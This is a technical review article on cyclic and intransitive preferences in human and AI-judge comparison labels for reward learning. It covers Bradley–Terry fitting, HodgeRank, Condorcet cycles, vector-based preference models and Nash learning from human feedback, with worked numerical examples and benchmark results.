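Another problem with research on clips is that many of the labels don't come from ordinary raters. In most of the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a program chose between clips by their true reward. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the human labellers were the researchers. The annotators for *AlignDiff* originally judged completely different samples, so the researchers had to go back to some of the annotators to measure agreement.

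The robot-arm data from *FARPLS* could fill part of this gap. The 30 clips make 435 pairs, and each person with the plain interface judged 105 of them, assigned roughly at random, so each should have completed about 56 closed triads by chance. If a person had a fixed ranking of the clips but mistakenly judged 12% of pairs against it, about 6 of the 56 triads would be circular. *FARPLS* measured consistency only with the repeats.

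### Loops in the choices of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares answers in place of a person, and it can compare every pair cheaply. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several AI judges compare all the candidate answers to each prompt in a test set. On average, 4.9% of prompts produced at least one loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The worst judge's rate was 6.7%.

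This rate is per prompt, not per triad, so it rises with the number of answers. A judge who has a fixed ranking of the answers but mislabels 10% of pairs will produce a loop on 9% of prompts with three answers and 25% of prompts with four.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports intransitivity rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges of long answers. It treats a triad as untestable if one answer beats both of the others in the first two comparisons, since the third comparison cannot then create a loop. If such triads are left out of the total, the rates will be higher than if all triads were counted.

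A judge with fewer loops isn't always more accurate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest loops but poor accuracy, while Qwen3-32B had the most loops but strong accuracy.

Irrelevant changes also affect AI judges' preferences. Jha found that three judges reversed their preference on 23.7% to 44.6% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. One of the three gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of pairs when the required output format changed. A person might favour the left-hand clip, but is unlikely to be affected this much by output format. The loop rates of AI judges therefore can't substitute for those of human raters.

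The cause of preference cycles is disputed even for AI judges. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* attributes most of them to noise, because removing them improved results on several tasks. But removing a genuine cycle might also help, because the remaining ranking is easier to learn. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead proposes a mixture model, in which a language model switches between several transitive orderings that form cycles when pooled.

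### A check for a new label set

An engineer collecting new labels can build in the missing tests. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people make 10,000 judgements in total at 50 cents each, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

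Twenty repeats per rater are enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank the other raters. If a rater's true reversal rate is 21%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Pooling the repeats of 50 such raters reduces this to 1.3 points. Repeats in a later session are a harder test of consistency. *Consistency is Key* cites two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval between judgements grew.

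Half of the repeats should swap the clips' sides. This exposes a rater who relies heavily on position but is a weak test for a mild bias. A rater who picks the left of two identical clips 60% of the time will contradict an earlier answer on 48% of repeats with the same layout and 52% with the sides swapped. It is easier to randomise the sides of all pairs and count how often each rater picks the left. With 700 labels, 60% would stand out clearly from 50%.

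To get closed triads, the engineer can take six clips and scatter all 15 pairs among the other questions, which gives 20 triads. The reversal rate on repeated questions provides a benchmark for the number of loops. If a rater has a fixed order and slips on each pair with probability $e$, the chance of a loop is $e(1-e)$, half the reversal rate of $2e(1-e)$. Loops can be rarer if most slips happen on close pairs. The rater in the three-clip Case V example would reverse 33% of answers on average but produce loops in 13% of triads.

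A loop rate well above half the reversal rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a majority cycle. The earlier rater with a fixed order and proportions of 95%, 95% and 55% would reverse 23% of answers but produce loops in 41% of triads.

A few "catch" pairs, which have an obvious answer, will help identify inattentive raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes both catch pairs and repeated pairs in a study where people judge how similar two texts are. The engineer should also record which rater gave each label, because the comparisons in the next table need this information.

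| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Few reversals, few loops, high agreement | One scale fits most answers | Fit the reward model |
| Few reversals, few loops, low agreement | Raters have different but stable preferences | Compare raters before pooling their labels |
| Many reversals, with loops at half that rate or less | Noise or close calls | Use longer clips, allow ties, or collect more labels |
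| Wrong answers to obvious pairs | Inattention | Shorten sessions or replace the rater |
| Few reversals, but the same loop keeps returning | Possible majority cycle | Repeat that triad many more times |

For the last row, a 60% majority takes about 150 repeats of each pair to confirm.

These checks cannot detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the engineer had in mind. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both could pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues, who give this example, therefore suggest interviewing some raters about how they understand the instructions.

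## What a scalar reward does with a majority cycle

An engineer who confirms a majority cycle still has to train the robot. Standard software fits scores to the three clips in the cycle without warning that no scores can match the majority on all three pairs.

### A balanced cycle

Suppose raters choose clip A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and judge the three pairs equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit follows from a simple rule. When a clip's score rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the clip's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the lowest loss, predicted and actual wins are therefore equal for every clip. Per judgement of each pair, A wins 2/3 of the time against B and 1/3 of the time against C, so the scores must satisfy

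$$\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \sigma(s_A - s_C) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1.$$

B and C also average one win each. Only equal scores meet all three conditions, and their shared value is arbitrary.

The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict two-thirds and have a loss of only

$$-\left(\tfrac23 \ln \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \ln \tfrac13\right) \approx 0.637.$$

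The difference of 0.057 remains however many labels the engineer collects and however large the network is.

Equal scores are a reasonable summary, because each clip beats one other clip and loses to another. But raters who can't tell the clips apart would produce the same scores and the same loss, so the engineer has to check each pair's proportions to notice the cycle.

### The same cycle with unequal counts

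Now suppose raters compare C with A only a tenth as often as they compare the other pairs. B still wins exactly half its comparisons, which puts it halfway between A and C. If $x$ is the gap between neighbours, the condition for A becomes

$$\sigma(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(2x) = \tfrac23 + 0.1 \times \tfrac13 = 0.7,$$

and the solution is $x = 0.516$. The fit puts A 1.03 above C and predicts that raters will choose A over C 74% of the time. In fact they choose C two-thirds of the time.

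| How often raters compare C with A, relative to each other pair | A's score minus C's | Predicted A over C | Loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as often | −0.59 | 36% | 0.657 |
| Equally often | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Half as often | 0.34 | 58% | 0.688 |
| A tenth as often | 1.03 | 74% | 0.657 |
| Never | 1.39 | 80% | 0.637 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. As the third pair becomes rarer, the model's prediction for it gets worse. Once it is rarer than the other pairs, the average loss still falls, because the third pair has less weight in the average. In the last row the loss is as low as it can be, but on the third pair the model confidently predicts the opposite of what raters would choose.

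The rarely compared pair also determines which item ranks first. A ranks first if C and A are rarely compared, B if A and B are, and C if B and C are.

Training can unintentionally produce unequal numbers of comparisons between pairs. The contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues judged whatever the agent was doing at the time, so they probably compared clips from neighbouring stages of training more often than early clips with late ones. If C is an early clip, B a middle one and A a late one, the fitted reward will rank the late behaviour highest even though raters prefer the early behaviour to it.

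The agent's progress can then change the reward again. Suppose the engineer fits the reward only to recent labels, and the agent mostly produces whichever behaviour scores highest, so that raters compare it with each of the others ten times as often as they compare those two with each other. While A scores highest, the common pairs are A with B and C with A, so the next fit puts C first. Once the agent switches to C, the next fit puts B first, and once it switches to B, the next fit puts A first. Raters prefer each new behaviour to the one before it, yet after three switches the agent is back at A. Keeping the old labels would dampen these swings.

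Equal counts don't guarantee a sensible order either. If raters choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%, the fit ranks them A-C-B, with gaps of 0.42 between adjacent items. This contradicts two of the three majorities, whereas A-B-C would contradict only one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that Bradley–Terry ranks items by Borda count, the sum of each item's winning proportions, when raters judge every pair equally often. A's large win over B gives A the highest count and B the lowest, so B ranks below C even though raters usually prefer B to C.

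### Consistent raters can produce a circular total

The two-thirds cycle needs no confused raters. The three rankings in Condorcet's paradox produce it, and so do quite different groups:

| Raters | Each link in the pooled cycle | Circular triads in one rater's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A third each rank the clips ABC, BCA and CAB, and nobody slips | 2/3 | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but answers wrongly a third of the time | 2/3 | 33% |
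| Two-thirds always answer in that loop, and the rest always answer in the reverse loop | 2/3 | 100% |

The fitted reward is the same in all three cases, and so is every other statistic calculated from the pooled proportions. A cycle in pooled labels is therefore no evidence that any individual has circular preferences. To fill in the last column, an engineer has to know who gave each label, and each rater has to judge all three pairs.

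If the same mixture of raters judges every pair, a cycle with all three majorities above two-thirds suggests that some raters are inconsistent, because the triangle inequality doesn't allow a mixture of rankings to produce one. But consistent raters can produce such a cycle if different raters judge different pairs. For example, if people who rank the clips ABC judge A against B, people who rank them BCA judge B against C, and people who rank them CAB judge C against A, all three majorities will be 100%. Contractors who work in shifts could come close to this.

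### Separating the scores from the loop

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, for measuring how much of a set of comparisons fits a scale. One version converts the proportion for each pair into log-odds. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to those log-odds, weighting each pair by its number of judgements. The cyclic remainder is the part of the log-odds that the score differences don't account for.

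For three clips the calculation is short. Let $Y_{AB}$ be the log-odds of choosing A over B, and add up the log-odds around the loop:

$$C = Y_{AB} + Y_{BC} + Y_{CA}$$

Score differences add up to zero around a loop, because the path ends at the clip where it began. The scores therefore can't account for any of $C$, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. If raters judge all pairs equally often, a third of $C$ goes into each pair's remainder.

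The next table splits four sets of proportions this way. The last column is the remainder's share of the total squared log-odds.

| A over B, B over C, C over A | Log-odds | Part that scores explain | Remainder on each pair | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, 67%, 67% | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 76%, 69%, 12.4% | 1.15, 0.80, −1.95 | 1.15, 0.80, −1.95 | 0 | 0% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.19, −0.60, −0.60 | 1.00 | 58% |
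| 95%, 95%, 45% | 2.94, 2.94, −0.20 | 1.05, 1.05, −2.10 | 1.90 | 62% |

The balanced cycle is entirely remainder, while the Bradley–Terry rater from the section on Thurstone's law has no remainder. The last row is the earlier rater with a fixed order and uneven error rates. This rater has no majority cycle, but has a larger cyclic share than the rater in the row above, who does have a majority cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit is also much worse for the last row, with an excess loss of 0.21 per comparison, compared with 0.057 for the balanced cycle. A large remainder means that a single Bradley–Terry scale fits badly, but only the proportions themselves show whether the majorities form a cycle.

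Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting the remainder with any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". But the certificate depends on which pairs raters compare and how often. If they compare C with A a tenth as often as the other pairs, least squares leaves a remainder of 0.17 on each of the common pairs and 1.73 on the rare one. The resulting scores put A 1.04 above C, almost the same as the Bradley–Terry fit, and the cyclic share falls from 100% to 36%. The curl is still 2.08, so it is safer to check the curl of each triad as well. If raters never compare C with A, there is no closed triad to check and the remainder is zero.

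Estimating the curl precisely also takes many answers per pair. In the balanced example, its standard error is about 1.2 with 10 answers per pair and 0.3 with 150. With one answer per pair the log-odds are infinite, but the engineer can score each answer as +1 or −1 instead. The curl is then 3 or −3 for a circular triad and 1 or −1 for any other, so counting the triads with a curl of 3 or −3 gives Kendall and Babington Smith's count.

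When raters haven't compared every pair, a loop of four or more clips can exist without any closed triad inside it. HodgeRank splits the remainder into inconsistency from these longer loops, which Jiang and colleagues call harmonic, and inconsistency from loops within triads. If most of the remainder comes from loops within triads, they consider the ranking unreliable for neighbouring items but sound on a coarse scale. In their example, gourmets might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A reward for hopping could also be useful on a coarse scale if raters' preferences among three good hops form a cycle but raters agree that all three are better than a fall.

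### When a reward exists at all

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say a reward captures a group's preferences if, in every pair, the item the majority prefers has the higher score. This is a much weaker requirement than a good Bradley–Terry fit. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

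If scores match every majority preference, there can't be a cycle, because an item in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some item must beat all the others. The engineer can give that item the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest until every item has a score.

Checking triads is enough to detect whether there is a majority cycle, because some of the items in any longer cycle also form a shorter one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. This argument holds only if every pair has a majority winner, so it doesn't apply to data with missing comparisons.

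Even when a reward that agrees with every majority exists, standard training can miss it. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses ABC and three rank them CAB. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so a correct reward would put C first. But all five raters prefer A to B, which gives A the highest Borda count. If raters judge all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward 0.31 higher than C's and predicts that 58% will choose A over C, when only 40% do. This error occurs without a cycle, because the fit depends on the size of the majorities.

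### How likely the theory makes cycles

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often cycles occur. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. Their main results concern a fixed panel of at least three raters and a growing number of responses, $n$. If each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, then

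$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Voting theorists call this assumption about rankings impartial culture.

A simple version of the argument shows why the probability approaches 1. Three raters can rank three responses in 6³, or 216, combinations, of which 12 (5.6%) are cyclic. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triads, each with an independent 5.6% chance of being cyclic, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%, though a typical triad still has only a 5.6% chance. The theorem gives the probability that no reward is perfect, not how bad the best one is. Liu and colleagues list that as an open problem and acknowledge that real labellers usually rank only a few responses.

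The theorem also holds when responses differ in popularity, under the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

This extension is less of a threat to reward models than it seems, because a scalar reward can fit the whole population exactly. In the Luce model, the chance that a rater ranks one response above another is the first response's share of their combined weight, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample. For example, if three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters has a 3.3% chance of a cycle, but a panel of 101 has a chance of well under 0.1%. If the weights are all equal, the population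 has no preference between any two responses, and a panel's majorities are due to chance. More raters would remove the cycles caused by a small panel, but in a population split between ABC, BCA and CAB they would make the cycle more likely to show up.

### Whether real rankings look like this

Few researchers believe that all rankings are equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls it "highly unrealistic" and cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox can occur but is probably not widespread.

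Much of the evidence concerns Condorcet winners, items that beat every other item by a majority. If there is no winner and there are no ties, there must be a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a winner, among the items below it.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections. Another 8% had an item that tied with some others but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every item lost to at least one other, so at least 6% of the elections contained a cycle. The true share may be higher, because elections with a winner may still have cycles among lower-ranked items. The collection includes Formula 1 races, the Tour de France and rankings of cities as well as ordinary elections.

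The same data help show how often a reward model would miss a majority winner. The Borda count picked the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one, but in only 77% of those from Formula 1. Bradley–Terry ranks items as the Borda count does when every pair is compared equally often, so it would have put the wrong item first in about 12% of all elections with a Condorcet winner, even though no cycle prevented it from ranking that winner first.

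Even under more realistic assumptions, there is often no Condorcet winner when there are many options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* also reports simulations in which 15 voters prefer options closer to their own position, a common assumption in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of simulations with three options, but in only 59% of those with 50.

Impartial culture is not the worst case. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that the chance of a winner ranges from 100%, when everyone has the same ranking, to well below the impartial culture figure, when the distribution of rankings is sufficiently antagonistic. The likelihood of a cycle therefore depends on the raters and the items, and none of these studies measured rankings of robot clips or chatbot answers. Most triads would be easy to order if an agent's clips included many obvious falls,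 but not if they included many good hops that differed only slightly.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why reward models work so well when voting theory finds so many faults in them. They answer that engineers usually pay for only one label per comparison, and they assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different labellers may judge different pairs.

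Under this assumption, a response's Borda count is its number of wins. If the labels form a ranking, the first response wins every comparison, the second wins all but one, and so on, so the Bradley–Terry fit recovers the order. A response that beats all the others comes first even if there is a cycle among the others. If three labels form a cycle, the three responses get equal scores.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the majority in the recorded labels, which is a single person's answer when each pair has only one label. Suppose the population has the balanced two-thirds cycle and the engineer collects one random label per pair. The labels form a loop a third of the time and a ranking the other two-thirds. When they form a ranking, the reward model reproduces it, even though the population has no such ranking. Another set of labellers could easily have produced a different ranking.

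A clean ranking also has no finite best fit, because the top response never loses. The fitted scores put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on when training stops or how strongly the engineer penalises large scores. These gaps matter to an agent that averages rewards.

The assumption that someone judges every pair is also hard to meet. It is plausible for OpenAI's labellers, who saw four to nine responses per prompt. But OpenAI asked them to rank the responses, and a single ranking can't contain a loop. The assumption is unrealistic for robot clips, since 700 labels would cover every pair among only 37 clips. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which unequal numbers of comparisons lead the fit to contradict a consistent majority order.

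When several people judge each pair, one recommendation is to replace their answers with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat, a voting method called the Copeland rule. In the example with five raters, this correctly puts C first. It also removes the effect of unequal counts from the two-thirds cycle. A, B and C each beat one other clip, so they get equal scores even if raters compare C with A a tenth as often as the other pairs, provided there are enough comparisons to establish the majority.

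The Copeland rule counts a majority of 51% as much as one of 99%. In the cycle with proportions of 90%, 60% and 60%, it gives all three clips the same score, ignoring that A's majority over B is much larger than the other two. Giving every pair equal total weight would also correct for unequal numbers of comparisons and would take the size of each majority into account, but it would still rank the clips A-C-B.

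### When a richer network exposes more cycles

So far each clip has had its own score. A reward network instead turns a clip into a list of features, called a representation or embedding, and calculates the score from those features, so two clips with the same features must get the same score.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when the network can distinguish more items. It divides the excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging items that raters treat differently, and the agreement cost comes from forcing the preferences that remain after merging onto one scale.

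Their first example is the balanced two-thirds cycle. Suppose the hopper moves forward but stays low in clip A, jumps high on the spot in B, and moves forward while jumping high in C. A network that detects only forward movement represents A and C identically. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so forward clips beat B half the time on average. Equal scores fit that perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. A network that also detects height distinguishes all three clips, so the cycle appears in the preferences it has to fit. The embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

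The total error hasn't changed, so a better network has only changed the explanation for it. An engineer who sees that the loss won't fall might keep adding features when none could help.

Dong and colleagues argue for something stronger, that the total can be worse with a very rich representation than with a moderate one. They prove that the agreement cost is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C^2\big],$$

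where $C$ is the curl of a random triad and $\kappa$ is $p(1-p)$ for its most lopsided pair. In the balanced example this bound is about a third of the actual cost. As a representation becomes finer, the embedding loss can only fall, while a lower bound on the agreement cost can only rise.

With unlimited data and perfect fitting, a finer representation can't increase the lowest achievable total loss, even if the lower bound on one part of that loss rises. The theorem assumes that the finer representation keeps all the information in the coarser one, so the network can still give the same scores as before.

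The theorem avoids this conclusion because it applies only to rewards whose prediction on each pair is no further from 50% than the proportion given to the network. This condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, excludes some ordinary Bradley–Terry fits. For the rater with proportions of 95%, 95% and 55%, the best fit predicts that A beats C 82% of the time, but the condition allows at most 55%.

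Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Given the argument above, the rise in the total beyond that size probably reflects imperfect fitting rather than a limit on scalar rewards. They don't report how many majority cycles the real datasets contain. The agreement cost can be high without any cycles, since it is higher for the rater with a fixed order and uneven error rates than for the balanced cycle.

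They also model training that changes which responses raters compare. Each round fits a reward and then makes high-scoring responses more common. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

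## Preference models without a single scalar

A reward model cannot fit a majority cycle because it predicts every choice from the gap between two scores. A pair model can, because it takes both items as input and gives each pair its own probability. But comparing ten chatbot answers takes 45 predictions instead of ten scores, and a prediction may change when the two answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that predictions still depend heavily on the order of the answers even when engineers shuffle it during training. They propose giving each item several numbers instead of one.

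### Vectors around a circle

Their General Preference Model represents each item as a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, $(x, y)$, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$s_{AB} = x_A y_B - y_A x_B = L_A L_B \sin(\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

where $L$ is a vector's length and $\theta$ is its angle, measured anticlockwise. The product is antisymmetric, which means that swapping A and B reverses its sign. If the model predicts that raters choose A over B 67% of the time, it must also predict that they choose B over A 33% of the time.

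A beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Three clips spaced evenly around a circle therefore beat one another in turn. These vectors reproduce the balanced two-thirds cycle from the previous section:

| Clip | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (0.895, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.447, 0.775) |
| C | 240° | (−0.447, −0.775) |

For A and B, the product is 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447), or 0.69, which is the log-odds of a two-thirds majority. The other two links, B over C and C over A, have the same value.

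An ordinary score is a special case. If every clip's vector has a reward $r$ as its first coordinate and 1 as its second, the product for clips A and B is $r_A - r_B$, the reward difference used in the Bradley–Terry model. All the vectors then end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they span less than half a turn and the preferences cannot form a loop.

For more complicated preferences, the model uses more pairs of coordinates and adds up their products. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates it can reproduce any table of log-odds exactly. They use a language model to compute the vectors, fix each vector's length at 1, and let the prompt determine how much weight each pair of coordinates gets.

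### Keeping the scalar separate

Suppose raters' preferences among three good hops form a cycle, but raters agree that all three are better than a fall. A General Preference Model with two coordinates can't represent these preferences. The fall's vector would have to lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from each hop's vector, so the three hops would have to fit within half a turn, which is impossible for three vectors in a cycle.

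Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, make this criticism about an item that beats everything in a cycle, and the same geometry applies to one that loses to everything. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the vector product:

$$s_{AB} = (r_A - r_B) + \text{cyclic part}$$

The fall can then get a low reward while the vectors represent the cycle among the hops, which is the same split that HodgeRank makes.

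Huang and colleagues also claim that the older model cannot guarantee room for a dominant item, however many coordinates it has. Their proof shows only that no dominant item can be added once the vectors of the items in the cycle are fixed. Different vectors might represent the same cycle and leave room. Another part of the proof gives an example with four coordinates, where two represent the cycle and the other two put one item above it. The hybrid is a restricted version of the older model with two extra coordinates, so its advantage is that it makes a common pattern easier to learn.

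Training also doesn't fully separate the two parts. The cyclic part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, where each vector had length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking, so an engineer can't use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

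### Benchmark results

Both teams started from two language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them on about 80,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where the model must usually pick the best of four. The table gives the percentage correct for the best version of each model.

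| Test | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9 | 82.3 | |
| RewardBench, Llama (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6 | 91.9 | |
| RewardBench, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
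| RewardBench 2, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model did much better. Huang and colleagues divided every model's score by 0.1 during training, but Zhang and colleagues list that setting only for their own model. This could explain part of the difference.

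The remaining gains are about as large as unintended changes in score. Huang and colleagues expected one version of the hybrid to do worse without its fixed vector length, but its score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points when they removed it.

Using these models to train a chatbot gave mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, the smaller General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry after three rounds (48.3% against 44.2%). But the answers were also a fifth longer, and correcting for length reversed the order (37.7% against 42.2%). With the same training algorithm, the hybrid led to a higher length-corrected win rate than Bradley–Terry when the preference models were based on Gemma (43.0% against 40.1%), but the two tied at 40.6% when the preference models were based on Llama.

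### Real cycles or something else?

The RewardBench gains can't come from predicting cycles in the test answers, because each question has one better and one worse answer, and a scalar can order any two answers correctly. The gains must come from another difference, such as extra parameters, prompt-dependent weights, or easier training. Extra parameters alone don't explain the gains well, since the hybrid with two cyclic coordinates beat the one with four in both RewardBench 2 comparisons. A fairer control would be a scalar model with the same extra outputs combined into a single score, but neither paper reports one.

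Both papers include tests on labels that contain loops, but the researchers made the loops themselves. UltraFeedback contains an AI model's ratings of chatbot answers on four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues looked for sets of three answers in which, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. They then labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the loop, although no human or AI rater had judged the answers that way overall.

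The General Preference Model got 100% on all four of these datasets, and Bradley–Terry got between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-way loop, so Bradley–Terry could not have scored above 66.7% on those loops. The researchers trained for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and tested on different pairs from the same dataset. These results show that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but they are no evidence that people have them.

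Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned which answer was best, then towards 100% as they learned the loop. The hybrid learned the best answer faster than the older model with four coordinates. With two coordinates, the older model never learned the loop, as the geometry would suggest.

A model that can fit a real cycle can also fit a false one. Six clips form 15 pairs, and the next table shows how many independent numbers each model can adjust to fit them if vectors can have any length.

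| Model | Independent numbers |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 5 |
| General Preference Model, 2 coordinates | 9 |
| General Preference Model, 4 coordinates | 14 |
| General Preference Model, 6 coordinates | 15 |

With two coordinates per clip, the General Preference Model can fit any three proportions for three clips, so no result could show it to be wrong. Thurstone's Case V can be tested on three clips, because it predicts how often a rater would choose A over C from the proportions for the other two pairs. The General Preference Model has less freedom when a neural network has to compute the coordinates from the content of the clips.

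Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the cycle is real, a model that fits it has an average loss of 0.673 on new answers, compared with 0.693 for Bradley–Terry. If the raters were guessing and the cycle is due to chance, the same model has a loss of 0.714, and Bradley–Terry still has 0.693. Fitting the cycle therefore lowers the loss by about 0.02 if it is real and raises it by about the same amount if it isn't, so the better choice depends on how many of the apparent cycles are real. Fresh answers from the same raters to the same closed triads would show how many are, but none were collected for either paper.

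Position bias can cause the same problem. A fixed layout can create a false cycle, as in the earlier example of three identical clips and a rater who favours the left. The General Preference Model will learn that cycle, even though its antisymmetric product prevents it from favouring whatever is on the left. Bradley–Terry will give the three clips equal scores, which happens to be correct, so randomising the sides matters even more with the General Preference Model.

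### What to optimise when nothing wins

An agent trained on a scalar reward looks for the behaviour with the highest score. In a cycle, every behaviour loses to another, so the engineer needs a different goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, and it can involve chance. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer what policy $\pi$ does to what $\pi'$ does, the goal is

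$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because a rival can copy it and win half the time. A theorem of von Neumann shows that some policy guarantees at least 50% against any rival. Two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching.

In the balanced cycle, the answer is to mix A, B and C equally. A rival that always does A ties a third of the time, faces B a third of the time and wins two-thirds of those comparisons, and faces C a third of the time and wins one-third of those:

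$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12$$

The same is true of rivals that always do B or always do C, and therefore of any mixture. Other policies are easier to beat. A policy that always does A loses to C two-thirds of the time, and one that splits its time evenly between A and B loses to A 58% of the time.

The equal mix is also more stable than the choice of the highest-scoring response. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose pooled preferences form this cycle. A reward model ranks one response first if one group is slightly smaller than the other two, and a different response first if that group is slightly larger. A small change in that group's size would therefore make an agent that maximises the reward switch completely from one response to the other. In the Nash mix, no response's share changes by more than two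 percentage points when the group falls from 34.3% to 32.3% of the population.

Mixing behaviours does not make raters happier on average. If a third of raters rank the clips ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, an agent that always does A gives a third of raters their favourite, a third their second choice and a third their last. An equal mix produces the same totals but gives every rater each of the three outcomes a third of the time. We cannot tell from the comparisons whether that is better, because it is a question about fairness. If the cycle is false and C is in fact the worst clip, an agent that mixes equally will spend a third of its time on the worst behaviour.

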